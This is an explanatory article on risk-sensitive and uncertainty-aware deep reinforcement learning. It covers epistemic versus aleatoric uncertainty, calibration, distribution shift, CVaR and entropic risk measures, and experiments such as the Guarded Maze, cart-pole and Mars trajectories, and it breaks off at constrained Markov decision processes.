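# Uncertainty-aware control policies and risk-sensitive deep reinforcement learning in unpredictable environments

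## Policies, uncertainty, risk and distribution shift: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. Engineers use deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks, to build controllers for drones, legged robots, robot arms and high-altitude balloons. Such a controller usually learns in a simulator or from previously recorded data, then operates in an environment that is partly random, differs in part from the training conditions, and may change.

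Two families of methods deal with this problem. Uncertainty-aware methods estimate how reliable a controller's predictions are. Risk-sensitive methods change the controller's objective so that rare bad outcomes count for more than they would in an average. Engineers often combine the two, but a controller can use either without the other.

### Agents, policies and returns

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the environment returns a new state s′ and a reward r, a number that scores the step. For a delivery robot, the state might consist of position, speed and battery charge, and its designers might set a positive reward for a completed delivery and a negative one for a collision. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities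 of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A real robot seldom has access to the full state and must rely on an observation o, such as a camera image.

A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The return is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task), often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

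G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Because chance plays a part, the same action in the same state can lead to many different returns, and their probabilities make up the return distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the mean of that distribution. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return after the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

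Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the best action available afterwards. An algorithm can find these values by starting with arbitrary estimates and repeatedly updating each one using this rule until they settle.

With a few hundred states, the algorithm can keep these values in a table. Tables stop working when states are very numerous, are continuous or are images, as Bista (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state or image as input and outputs an approximate value for each action. One common design is the deep Q-network (DQN). Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it is trained to reduce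 the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

Replacing the table with a network makes it harder to tell which states the agent has never met. A table has a blank, or at least a visit count of zero, for such a state. A network outputs a number for any input, and the number doesn't indicate whether training covered that input.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more data does not remove it, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions: how a coin will land, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili would put both at fifty-fifty, so the probability alone does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. But a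 dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, which is epistemic, whereas the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric.

The line between randomness and ignorance depends on the model in use. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an observer who knows a coin's full physical state. That observer could predict the result better than chance, and what had seemed random would turn out to be ignorance. Similarly, a drone with a wind sensor can partly predict gusts that are pure chance to a drone without one.

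The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters for action when an agent can wait, decline or gather information, because more information can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. An agent that must choose immediately can only act on its overall probabilities, whatever their origin, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often use this argument to dismiss the distinction. In reinforcement learning, estimates of epistemic uncertainty have opposite uses during training and after deployment. During training, as Charpentier and colleagues point out, high epistemic uncertainty marks a region worth exploring, while high aleatoric uncertainty may mark one that is merely noisy or dangerous. After deployment, high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to flag the situation as unfamiliar.

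More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, so the usual shorthand for it, "the reducible kind", needs a qualification. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two conditions. In the first, which supplies all the training data, every label is a coin flip. In the second, a hidden bit fixes the label. A single sample from the second condition reveals the bit, but even a million from the first carry no information about it. Similarly, if a car were trained only on dry roads, another million dry kilometres would not settle how it brakes on ice.

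Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. Adding only a little data from the missing condition has limited benefit, because the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that condition's share of the data. Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks, a widely used estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same.

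### Calibration

Calibration is the usual minimum test of a probability forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they assign probability p happen with frequency p. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), decision makers can act on calibrated probabilities as though these were the best possible predictions, whatever losses they face.

Calibration is still a weak test. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts rain with probability 0.3 every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) adds a decision, in which a person prepares for rain only when its probability exceeds one half. Over 100 days, that person never takes an umbrella and gets wet 30 times.

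Suppose a second forecaster gives a 0.9 chance of rain on 30 of those days and about 0.04 on the other 70. It rains on 27 of the 30 days and 3 of the 70, so the second forecaster is calibrated too. The same person now gets wet three times and carries the umbrella unnecessarily three times.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, shows that a predictor can be calibrated even if it ignores its observation. A collision alarm that always output the fleet's average collision rate would therefore be calibrated, but it would not help a robot steer. The alarm lacks what forecasters call sharpness or refinement. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) observes that the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality, splits into a calibration part and a sharpness part, and that informative forecasts are harder to keep calibrated.

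Calibration also depends on the conditions in which the forecasts are made. The constant forecast of 0.3 is no longer calibrated if the forecaster moves to a town where it rains on half the days.

### Where conditions can change

That move is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a predictor or policy is trained and those in which it is used. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) breaks one step of interaction into its parts and identifies which part has changed. Four of the parts lie outside the policy, and a commuter's drive to work can illustrate each.

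| What changes | Probability affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | p(s₀) | The driver sets out from a hotel across town instead of from home. |
| Transitions | p(s′ given s, a) | The road has iced over, and the same pressure on the brake stops the car much later. |
| Rewards | p(r given s, a, s′) | The city has turned a lane into a bus lane, and the usual drive now earns a fine. |
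| Observations | p(o given s) | The road is the same, but the windscreen has fogged up. |

Wibowo and colleagues add a fifth place where shift can arise, inside the machine itself. When engineers compress a network to fit a small chip, the same learned parameters may produce different actions. A shift can occur between training and deployment, during operation, or both.

Under their definition, the data can change without a shift. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule produce a new scene at every step, but the transitions stay the same. The transitions shift if the obstacles begin to move two cells per step.

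Some shifts do not change what the agent observes until it acts. In one example from the same paper, an agent starts 70% of its episodes on the left, and its camera shows the side correctly. Then the share of episodes starting on the left falls to 30%, and at the same time the camera image becomes mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so the agent can detect the change only by moving and seeing the image move the wrong way. Black ice is similar for a driver who mistakes it for wet road. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images would miss both shifts.

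Robustness to one kind of shift is therefore poor evidence of robustness to another, and a claim that a policy is "robust to distribution shift" is incomplete unless it specifies the shift. Wibowo and colleagues compared methods across published benchmarks and in their own experiments with three standard algorithms in a small grid world. They found that the ranking of methods depended on which part had shifted, and no method always came first.

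### From a distribution to a single number

To choose between actions, an agent has to rank their return distributions. A risk measure makes this possible by turning each distribution into one number, by default the mean. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, use two lotteries to show what the mean leaves out. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for certain. Both have a mean of 50, but most people choose the certain payment.

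Control engineers have long had the alternative of planning for the worst case. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, say this approach has been very successful in aerospace, but it requires firm bounds on what can go wrong and may produce policies too cautious to use. Risk-averse measures fall between the average and the worst case.

In the definitions below, Z is the return, and a larger value of every measure is better. Finance and control texts often define these measures for losses instead, which reverses some signs.

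- The mean is E[Z].
- Value at risk at level α, VaR(α), is the α-quantile of the return, the largest z for which P(Z < z) ≤ α.
- Conditional value at risk at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes: CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(u) du. An equivalent form, which suits optimisation better, is the maximum over η of η − (1/α) E[max(η − Z, 0)].
- The entropic risk measure with parameter β > 0 is −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βZ)].

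At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and a smaller α makes it more risk-averse. Networks that learn the quantiles of the return can estimate the CVaR integral directly. In the entropic measure, the exponential makes low returns dominate the average, especially when β is large. This measure approaches the mean as β approaches zero.

### Two routes

For example, a robot may have two routes to its destination. The fast route returns 10 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the robot crashes and the return is −50. The slow route always returns 6.

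| Risk measure | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7 | 6 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 10 | 6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | (0.05 × (−50) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −20 | 6 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | −10 ln(0.95e⁻¹ + 0.05e⁵) ≈ −20.5 | 6 |

The fast route has the higher mean return, but the slow route has a much higher CVaR at α = 0.1. Half of the fast route's worst 10% of outcomes are crashes and half are ordinary successes, so they average −20. For any α of 0.05 or more, the fast route's CVaR is 10 − 3/α. This equals 6 at α = 0.75, so the slow route is better at every α below 0.75, and even mild caution changes the decision. Below α = 0.05, the tail contains only crashes and CVaR stays at −50. A certain return of −49 would then rank above the fast route, which is absurdly cautious.

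VaR gives the odd result in the table. A crash has probability 0.05, which is below the cut-off of 0.1, so it does not affect the figure, and VaR would still be 10 if the crash penalty were 5,000. VaR can also be misleading when risks add up. Each fast trip has a VaR of 10, but over three independent fast trips the chance of at least one crash is about 14%. That is above the cut-off, so the VaR of the total is −30, far worse than the 18 for three slow trips.

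Wang and Chapman explain the general point using coherence, a set of four consistency conditions from financial mathematics. CVaR meets all four. VaR fails the condition that combining risks should not create extra risk. The entropic measure fails the condition that multiplying every outcome by a constant should multiply the risk by the same constant. This matters when designing rewards, because rescaling them can change which route the robot takes. With β = 0.005, the fast route's entropic value is about 6.5 and the robot takes it. If every reward is multiplied by ten and β stays the same, the robot takes the slow route.

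People often explain the entropic measure as the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Wang and Chapman warn that this approximation may be poor, and the fast route, whose variance is 171, is an example. At β = 0.1, the approximation gives about −1.6, but the true value is −20.5. At β = 0.01, it gives 6.1 instead of 5.97, a small error but enough to change which route is chosen.

The entropic measure is easier to compute than CVaR. Without discounting, it satisfies a form of the Bellman equation in which the best action depends only on the current state. CVaR of the total return has no such equation in general, because whether the next loss falls in the worst tail depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. The usual remedy is to add a running record of that reward to the state, which makes the problem larger. Wang and Chapman report that, for a simulated stormwater system, the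 entropic solution took 10 minutes and the CVaR solution 136 hours on the same 30 processor cores, using code they had not tuned for speed. They nevertheless see CVaR becoming more widely used, partly because its parameter α is easier to interpret than the entropic measure's β, since α is a fraction of bad cases.

Learning algorithms reproduce the two-route pattern without anyone calculating the value of each route for them. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step costs 1 and a fall costs 30. The row beside the cliff is the shortest route to the goal but has a 2% chance of slipping at each step. The far row is longer and has no slips. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates mean returns by trial and error, learned to take the row beside the cliff. Under an entropic-style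 objective, the learned policies became more risk-averse as the risk parameter rose.

### When the odds are wrong

The example so far assumes a crash probability of 0.05. Suppose a transition shift after training, such as a wet surface, doubles it to 0.10. The fast route's mean then falls from 7 to 4, and the risk-neutral choice no longer has the highest mean. The break-even crash probability is about 0.067, which is uncomfortably close to the original estimate.

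Testing may not reveal the difference. The probability of completing twenty trial runs without a crash is about 36% if the true crash rate is 5%, and about 12% if it is 10%. Twenty clean runs therefore leave much of the epistemic uncertainty about the crash rate, in addition to the aleatoric uncertainty about whether any given run will crash.

A robot that follows CVaR at level 0.1 takes the slow route in either case. It gives up 1 per trip on average if the original estimate was right and gains 2 if the rate has doubled. The gain is more than luck, because risk aversion under fixed odds is mathematically linked to planning for worse odds. But the protection depends on where the shift occurs. If a flood makes the slow route dangerous, its CVaR computed from old data is still 6 at every α, so the robot still takes that route at the most cautious setting.

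Better information can help more than caution. Suppose the 5% failure rate is an average over two kinds of day. Three days in four are clear, and the fast route never fails. The fourth is foggy, and the fast route fails 20% of the time. A forecast of 5% every morning is calibrated, but it leaves the robot to choose between an average of 7 on the fast route and a certain 6 on the slow one. On foggy days, the fast route's mean is −2. A robot that can detect fog takes the slow route on those days and the fast route on clear ones, so it averages 9 and never crashes.

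### From 1972 to deep networks

Risk-sensitive control is much older than deep learning. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) replaced the expected reward with the "certain equivalent", the sure amount a decision maker would accept in place of the gamble, and showed how to compute the best policy over finite and infinite horizons. They used the entropic criterion, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit them with the name "risk-sensitive", which many writers still use only for the entropic measure. CVaR took its modern form only in the early 2000s.

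Early work on decision processes dealt with problems in which people could list the states and write down the probabilities. Deep networks extended control to camera images and other inputs that nobody can list, but made the numbers used to make decisions much harder to check. Charpentier and colleagues note that a standard DQN outputs only an estimated mean for each action, with no indication of spread or reliability. Two other popular algorithms, PPO and A2C, provably give overconfident predictions for extreme inputs when they use a common type of network. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate overconfidence in image classification with two photographs that a strong network mislabelled as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with 83% and 88% certainty. If a robot computes CVaR from the outputs of such a network, the result is no more reliable than those outputs.

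## A guarded maze: training on the worst episodes

The comparison of two routes assumed the odds were known. A learning agent has to discover both the routes and the odds by trial and error, and it rarely encounters the outcomes that matter most for CVaR. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, using a small simulated maze in which the shortest way to the goal sometimes brings a large penalty.

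The Guarded Maze is an 8-by-8 square with a few walls. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and moves one unit left, right, up or down at each step, with some random error. Reaching the target earns 16 points. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a toll drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent observes only its own position, so it can't tell whether the guard is there.

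The agent loses an average of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per crossing, which is less than it would lose from the extra steps on the long path, so the short path has the higher mean return. But the toll exceeds 44 points in 5% of crossings, and in those cases it averages about 76. A policy that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 therefore takes the long path.

### Learning from the bottom of the batch

Greenberg and colleagues trained their agents with policy gradients. The policy π_θ assigns a probability to each action, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, then changes θ to make the actions in high-return episodes more probable. For the ordinary mean of the return R, the direction of change is

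∇E[R] = E[ R × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ given sₜ) ]

The formula doesn't need a model of the maze. An episode's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ.

The CVaR version starts from the second definition given earlier, the maximum over η of η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)]. The best η is q, the α-quantile of the returns. Near a maximum, small changes in η have no first-order effect, so the gradient can treat q as a constant:

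∇CVaR(α) = (1/α) E[ 1{R ≤ q} × (R − q) × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ given sₜ) ]

Here 1{R ≤ q} equals 1 for episodes at or below the quantile and 0 for the rest. In practice the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort them by return and take the α-quantile of the batch as an estimate of q.
3. Discard every episode above it.
4. Give each remaining episode the weight (R − q)/(αN) and update θ.

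With α = 0.05, a batch of 100 episodes leaves the worst five. Suppose their returns are −90, −70, −60, −45 and −40. The estimate of q is then −40, and the weights R − q are −50, −30, −20, −5 and 0. The last weight is zero, so only four of the 100 episodes contribute to the update. Their weights are all negative, so the update makes the actions in those episodes less probable and never directly reinforces a good action.

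Greenberg and colleagues used batches of 400 episodes. At α = 0.05, that leaves the worst 20 for training. At α = 0.01, the level they chose for two other tasks, it leaves only four.

### Blindness to success

The discarded episodes are also the successful ones. At the start of training, the agent reached the target by the short path in about 70% of episodes and by the long path in about 10%. The CVaR gradient soon steered it away from the guarded zone, and the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50% around the fifteenth batch. None of these long-path episodes fell in the worst 5%, so the optimiser never learned from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

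After about ten batches, the agent usually reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst 5% of episodes. These episodes all scored −32, because the step penalty stops accumulating at that point. The quantile was also −32, so every difference R − q was zero and the gradient vanished. Learning stopped, apart from the effect of leftover momentum in the optimiser.

More generally, training can get stuck when a fraction b of episodes share the same lowest return and b is larger than α. The probability that it escapes within n updates is then at most n × exp(−2N(b − α)²). For α = 0.05, b = 0.25 and N = 400, the chance of escape in a million updates is below one in ten million. In the maze, b reached 0.9.

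Larger batches don't help. Escape requires a batch in which, by chance, fewer than 5% of the episodes have the lowest return, and this becomes less likely as N grows. Starting from a policy trained on the mean return doesn't help either, because that policy takes the short path.

### Two remedies that work only together

Greenberg and colleagues' first remedy, soft risk, starts training at α = 1, where the objective is the ordinary mean, and lowers α linearly to its target over the first 80% of training. Early on, the optimiser learns from every episode, including those on the long path. Used alone, soft risk still failed. The agent learned to prefer the short path while α was high, and by the time α was low enough to discourage that, the agent had stopped trying the long path.

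The second remedy makes bad conditions more common during training. A sampler controls the probability of a guard and the mean toll, which start at 0.2 and 32. After each batch, it uses the cross-entropy method to refit both numbers to the low-return episodes, so the next batch contains more guards and higher tolls. A fifth of each batch still uses the original settings, in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent learns.

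The algorithm weights each episode by its probability under the original settings divided by its probability under the new ones, so that the objective still reflects the real odds. If the sampler raises the guard's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, then, ignoring the size of the toll, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and one without gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Greenberg and colleagues prove that a perfect sampler, one that drew only from the worst fraction α of episodes, would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its usual value, which would make up for the discarded data.

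Only the combination of the two, called CeSoR, learned the long path. The sampler alone did not fix the blindness to success. Greenberg and colleagues argue that soft risk exposes the optimiser to good strategies, while the sampler preserves the aversion to risk. This is slightly puzzling, because exact weights would restore the original odds on average, so the sampler would only make the estimate less noisy. The experiments limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which makes the harshest episodes count for more than they should and may explain part of the effect.

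CeSoR also did better on the two tasks with α = 0.01. In a driving game, the agent follows an erratic car that occasionally brakes hard. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines', and the plain CVaR gradient did worse than risk-neutral training even on CVaR. The other task was to allocate servers to incoming requests. The plain CVaR gradient kept eight servers running at all times, whereas CeSoR normally kept five and added more during surges. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17% lower and its mean cost 33% lower, so the plain policy ran extra servers because it had learned poorly, not because safety required them.

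### Capping returns instead of discarding them

The sampler needs some control over the training conditions, which usually means a simulator. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) reports the same vanishing gradient in a modified maze and proposes a fix without that requirement, which mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. The mixture is mainly useful when the two kinds of policy should act alike in most states.

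Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but reduce any return above a cap C to C itself. The justification is short. Since max(η − R, 0) equals η − min(R, η), the CVaR formula becomes

η − (1/α)(η − E[min(R, η)])

Once η is fixed, the policy affects only E[min(R, η)], the mean of the capped return. A policy that maximises this mean also maximises CVaR if the cap equals the α-quantile of the best policy's returns. Successful episodes now count as better than bad ones, but the agent gains nothing by exceeding the cap. The objective is an ordinary mean, so standard algorithms can optimise it. Each step's reward is the change in the capped running total, and the agent's state includes that total.

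Nobody knows the best policy's quantile in advance, so Mead and colleagues track the current policy's quantile with a moving average and never let the cap fall below a chosen minimum. The CVaR of any known policy, such as one that does nothing, is a valid minimum because it can't exceed the best policy's quantile.

They tested the method on a harder maze without the 32-point limit on step charges. In the original maze, wandering has a better CVaR than incurring the worst tolls. Without the limit, wandering can lose up to 161 points, and the short path becomes an attractive compromise. They ran each method six times. One baseline combined the CVaR gradient with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update.

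| Method | Learned the long path | Learned the short path | Failed to learn a route to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR gradient with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a discrete-grid version of the maze, the PPO baseline also found the long path reliably, but return capping needed about half as many training steps. The results depended heavily on the minimum cap. The theoretically correct value, the best policy's own quantile, was the worst choice in both mazes because training then settled on the short path. With a low minimum, any route to the target reaches the cap early in training, so the extra steps on the long path don't lower the agent's capped return and it has time to discover that path. In a lunar landing task, Mead and colleagues had to train a risk-neutral policy first to find a minimum that worked, which took another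 400,000 training steps.

They did not test return capping against CeSoR, so it's unclear which is better where both apply. Capping's advantage is that it needs no control over the environment. But it doesn't make rare disasters more frequent in the data, so a sampler should do better when most batches contain no disasters.

A later method, from Luo and Delage's *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), adds a term for the average of the quantiles below α. That average is CVaR itself, so the objective stays the same, but quantiles satisfy a form of the Bellman equation, so this method too can learn from every episode. In the paper's experiments, it substantially improved on the plain CVaR gradient and consistently outperformed the other existing methods.

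### What caution buys when the odds change

An agent on the long path pays no tolls, so it makes no difference to its return whether the guard appears in 20% of episodes or in all of them. CVaR gives a more general protection of this kind, which is easiest to see in its dual form:

CVaR(α) = minimum over w of E[w(Z) × Z], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

The function w multiplies the probability of each outcome. CVaR is thus the lowest mean return that changing these probabilities can produce, if w never exceeds 1/α. The mean is lowest when w equals 1/α for the worst fraction α of outcomes and zero for the rest, which leaves the average of the worst cases.

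The fast route from the earlier example crashes with probability 0.05. At α = 0.5 the largest allowed factor is 2, so the crash probability can rise to 0.10, as it did on the wet surface, and the mean falls to 4. The direct formula, 10 − 3/α, gives the same mean. The two break-even points found earlier also agree, since dividing 0.05 by the break-even α of 0.75 gives the break-even crash probability of about 0.067.

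This gives a guarantee for a fixed policy. If a shift makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as before, the mean return after the shift will be at least the CVaR before it. At α = 0.05, the limit is a factor of 20. An outcome here is a whole episode, so small changes in the transition probabilities compound over its steps and can reach this limit in a long task. For example, if gusts become 5% more likely at every step, the probability of a particular episode with 62 gusts can rise more than twentyfold.

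Robust Markov decision processes approach the same problem from the other side. The designer replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a range of possible ones, P(s, a), and looks for the policy with the best mean under the worst of them. If the worst case can differ independently for each state and action, the Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

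A designer who believes the fast route's crash probability is between 0.03 and 0.08 would use 0.08. The route's mean is then 5.2, so the robot takes the slow route. With this method, the designer states assumptions explicitly rather than implying them through the choice of α. The method can also be more cautious, because it may assume the worst case at every step, whereas CVaR of the total return limits the total pessimism over the whole episode. Applying CVaR separately at each step is a different objective. Neither approach directly limits how often crashes happen, which is the purpose of safety constraints.

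The entropic risk measure has a dual form too. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use it to connect risk-sensitive training with robustness. With β > 0 for risk aversion, as before,

−(1/β) ln E_P[exp(−βZ)] = minimum over Q of { E_Q[Z] + (1/β) KL(Q, P) }

P is the original distribution, Q is a changed one, and KL(Q, P) is the relative entropy, a measure of how far Q departs from P. CVaR allows any change within a fixed limit without penalty. The entropic measure has no limit but penalizes larger departures more. Its worst Q multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to exp(−βZ).

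For the fast route at β = 0.01, the worst Q raises the crash probability from 0.05 to about 0.088. The mean falls to 4.75, and adding the penalty of 1.22 gives the 5.97 found earlier. At β = 0.1, the crash probability in the worst Q is about 0.955, so the robot is planning for a world in which the fast route almost always fails. This is why the route's entropic value was as low as −20.5.

Both dual forms can only reweight outcomes that already have some probability under P. Multiplying a probability of zero by 1/α still gives zero, and the relative entropy is infinite for any Q that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under P. If the guard moves to the long path after training, the agent will walk into the toll however small its α, as with the flooded slow route.

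In practice the limit is stricter, because the agent learns from a finite sample. Greenberg and colleagues trained each maze agent on 250 batches of 400 episodes, or 100,000 in total. An event that happens once in a million episodes has less than a 10% chance of appearing during that training.

### Tests in altered environments

Noorani and colleagues tested entropic training on cart-pole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole. They trained policies with a pole length of 0.5 and tested them at lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The risk-neutral policies did well near 0.5, but their worst-case performance dropped at other lengths. The risk-averse policies remained stable over a wider range. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, one risk-averse algorithm showed a similar advantage, while another improved robustness only for small changes in a link's length.

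The dual form doesn't really explain these gains. Cart-pole's physics is deterministic, so with a longer pole the same push from the same position produces a motion that was impossible in training. The relative entropy between the two environments is therefore infinite, so the guarantee is empty. Perhaps risk-averse training produced policies that keep the pole further from falling, and this margin happened to help with other poles.

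Entropic training also has a numerical problem. The simplest algorithms learn the expected exponential of the return, and cart-pole returns reach 500. With a risk parameter of 1, the exponential is either e⁵⁰⁰, about 10²¹⁷, or e⁻⁵⁰⁰, and standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent neither. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) avoids this by having the network output the logarithm of the exponential value, then rescaling and clipping the gradients. This method learned optimal cart-pole policies at all four risk settings tested, whereas learning the exponential directly worked at only one.

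They then tested the full algorithm on three simulated robots, each with a region where the reward was very noisy. The algorithm learned to stay out of the region while keeping its average return comparable to other risk-averse methods', and it beat the earlier entropic algorithm of Noorani and colleagues on all three robots. Because the noisy region was present during training, the results are evidence of risk aversion under known conditions but not of robustness to new ones.

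*Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) turns the dual form into a training procedure. The algorithm learns one model of the environment from data and a second, pessimistic model that is penalized by relative entropy for departing from the first. It then trains the policy in the pessimistic model. One example in the paper has three actions. The first gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, the second gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the third always gives 1. The first has the highest mean reward, 2. At β = 1, the worst reweighting cuts its chance of giving 4 from 50% to about 2%, and its entropic value falls to 0.68, so a risk-averse agent prefers the certain 1.

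*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for Designing Robust Low-Thrust Interplanetary Trajectories*, from the University of Maryland, describes a more demanding test of altered conditions. Srinivas and Martin trained policies to fly a simulated 1,000-kilogram spacecraft from Earth to Mars in 359 days. Small spacecraft often use cheap, lightly tested parts, and several have had thrusters fail or underperform in ways nobody had planned for. Srinivas and Martin therefore introduced thrust errors only in testing.

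The three kinds of error were random noise in each manoeuvre, a thruster misaligned by 5 degrees, and a complete loss of thrust for up to three of the 40 time steps. The reward penalised fuel use and, more heavily, failing to match Mars's position or velocity at the end. The researchers compared ordinary PPO with a version that used the entropic-style exponential objective. They trained each method five times and ran 1,000 test trajectories for each trained policy under each condition. The table shows mean returns, with risk parameters of magnitude 0.005 for the risk-averse and risk-seeking versions.

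| Test condition | Ordinary PPO | Risk-averse | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | −10 | 95 | 45 |
| Thrust noise | −81 | 48 | −34 |
| Misaligned thruster | −141 | −10 | −83 |
| Missed thrust | −103 | 7 | −76 |

The risk-averse policy was clearly the best in every condition. With a misaligned thruster, it missed Mars's position by an average of 1.0% of the planet's distance from the Sun, compared with 4.0% for ordinary PPO. Srinivas and Martin conclude that the exponential objective makes policies more robust to errors that were absent from training.

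The results support a weaker conclusion, because the risk-averse policy was already 105 points ahead without errors, and the errors widened its lead by only 5 to 26 points. Most of its advantage came from better training on the original task. Without errors, ordinary PPO's returns had a standard deviation of 118, compared with 15 for the risk-averse version, so PPO may have trained unreliably. The risk-seeking policy also beat PPO in all four conditions, which protection against worse odds can't explain. Srinivas and Martin suggest that both risk-sensitive objectives led to better exploration.

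Reweighting may still have helped. The simulated flight was deterministic, but the policy chose each thrust partly at random during training, so training included thrusts that were slightly too strong, too weak or off-centre. A small actuator error has much the same effect on a spacecraft as one of these random choices. In that sense, the errors were closer to the training data than a longer pole is to a cart-pole agent's training data.

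The cautious policy also used more fuel. Without errors, its spacecraft arrived with an average mass of 391 kilograms, compared with 429 for PPO's. The benefit also depended on the risk parameter. At 0.01, twice the best setting, the risk-averse version scored below ordinary PPO without errors and only modestly above it with errors. Srinivas and Martin found the better value by trial and error, which they acknowledge isn't feasible for a real mission.

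## Robots among hazards: weighing the mission against safety

The maze and Mars flight tasks combined success and harm in a single return. Designers of robots that work near people often measure the two separately, so that they can see how much harm a policy causes regardless of how well it does its job. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with a separate score for each. A small robot earns reward for reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing a box, and incurs a cost, typically 1 for every time step it spends in a hazardous area. In most tasks the goal and hazards move to new random places for each episode, which can last 1,000 steps. A successor, Safety-Gymnasium, adds running robots that incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit.

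Let R be the total reward in an episode and C the total cost. The methods below differ in how they weigh R against C.

### A fixed price for each violation

The simplest method subtracts the cost from the reward and trains on the difference:

maximise E[R] − λE[C]

The weight λ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. Suppose a shortcut through the hazards earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 40, and a detour earns 7 at a cost of 10. The shortcut scores higher at λ = 0.09 (6.4 against 6.1), but the detour scores higher at λ = 0.11 (5.9 against 5.6). A small increase in the weight therefore switches the robot to the detour and cuts its cost from 40 to 10, and the designer doesn't know before training at what weight this switch will happen.

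The right weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, used weights between 0.06 and 0.15 for navigation tasks, where rewards are in the tens, and between 20 and 30 for running tasks, where they are in the thousands. *SafeDojo* (2026) adds that a fixed penalty sets no safety boundary, so training can still favour behaviour that earns a high reward but exceeds the acceptable cost.

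### A budget for the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function and a budget d to the ordinary model:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

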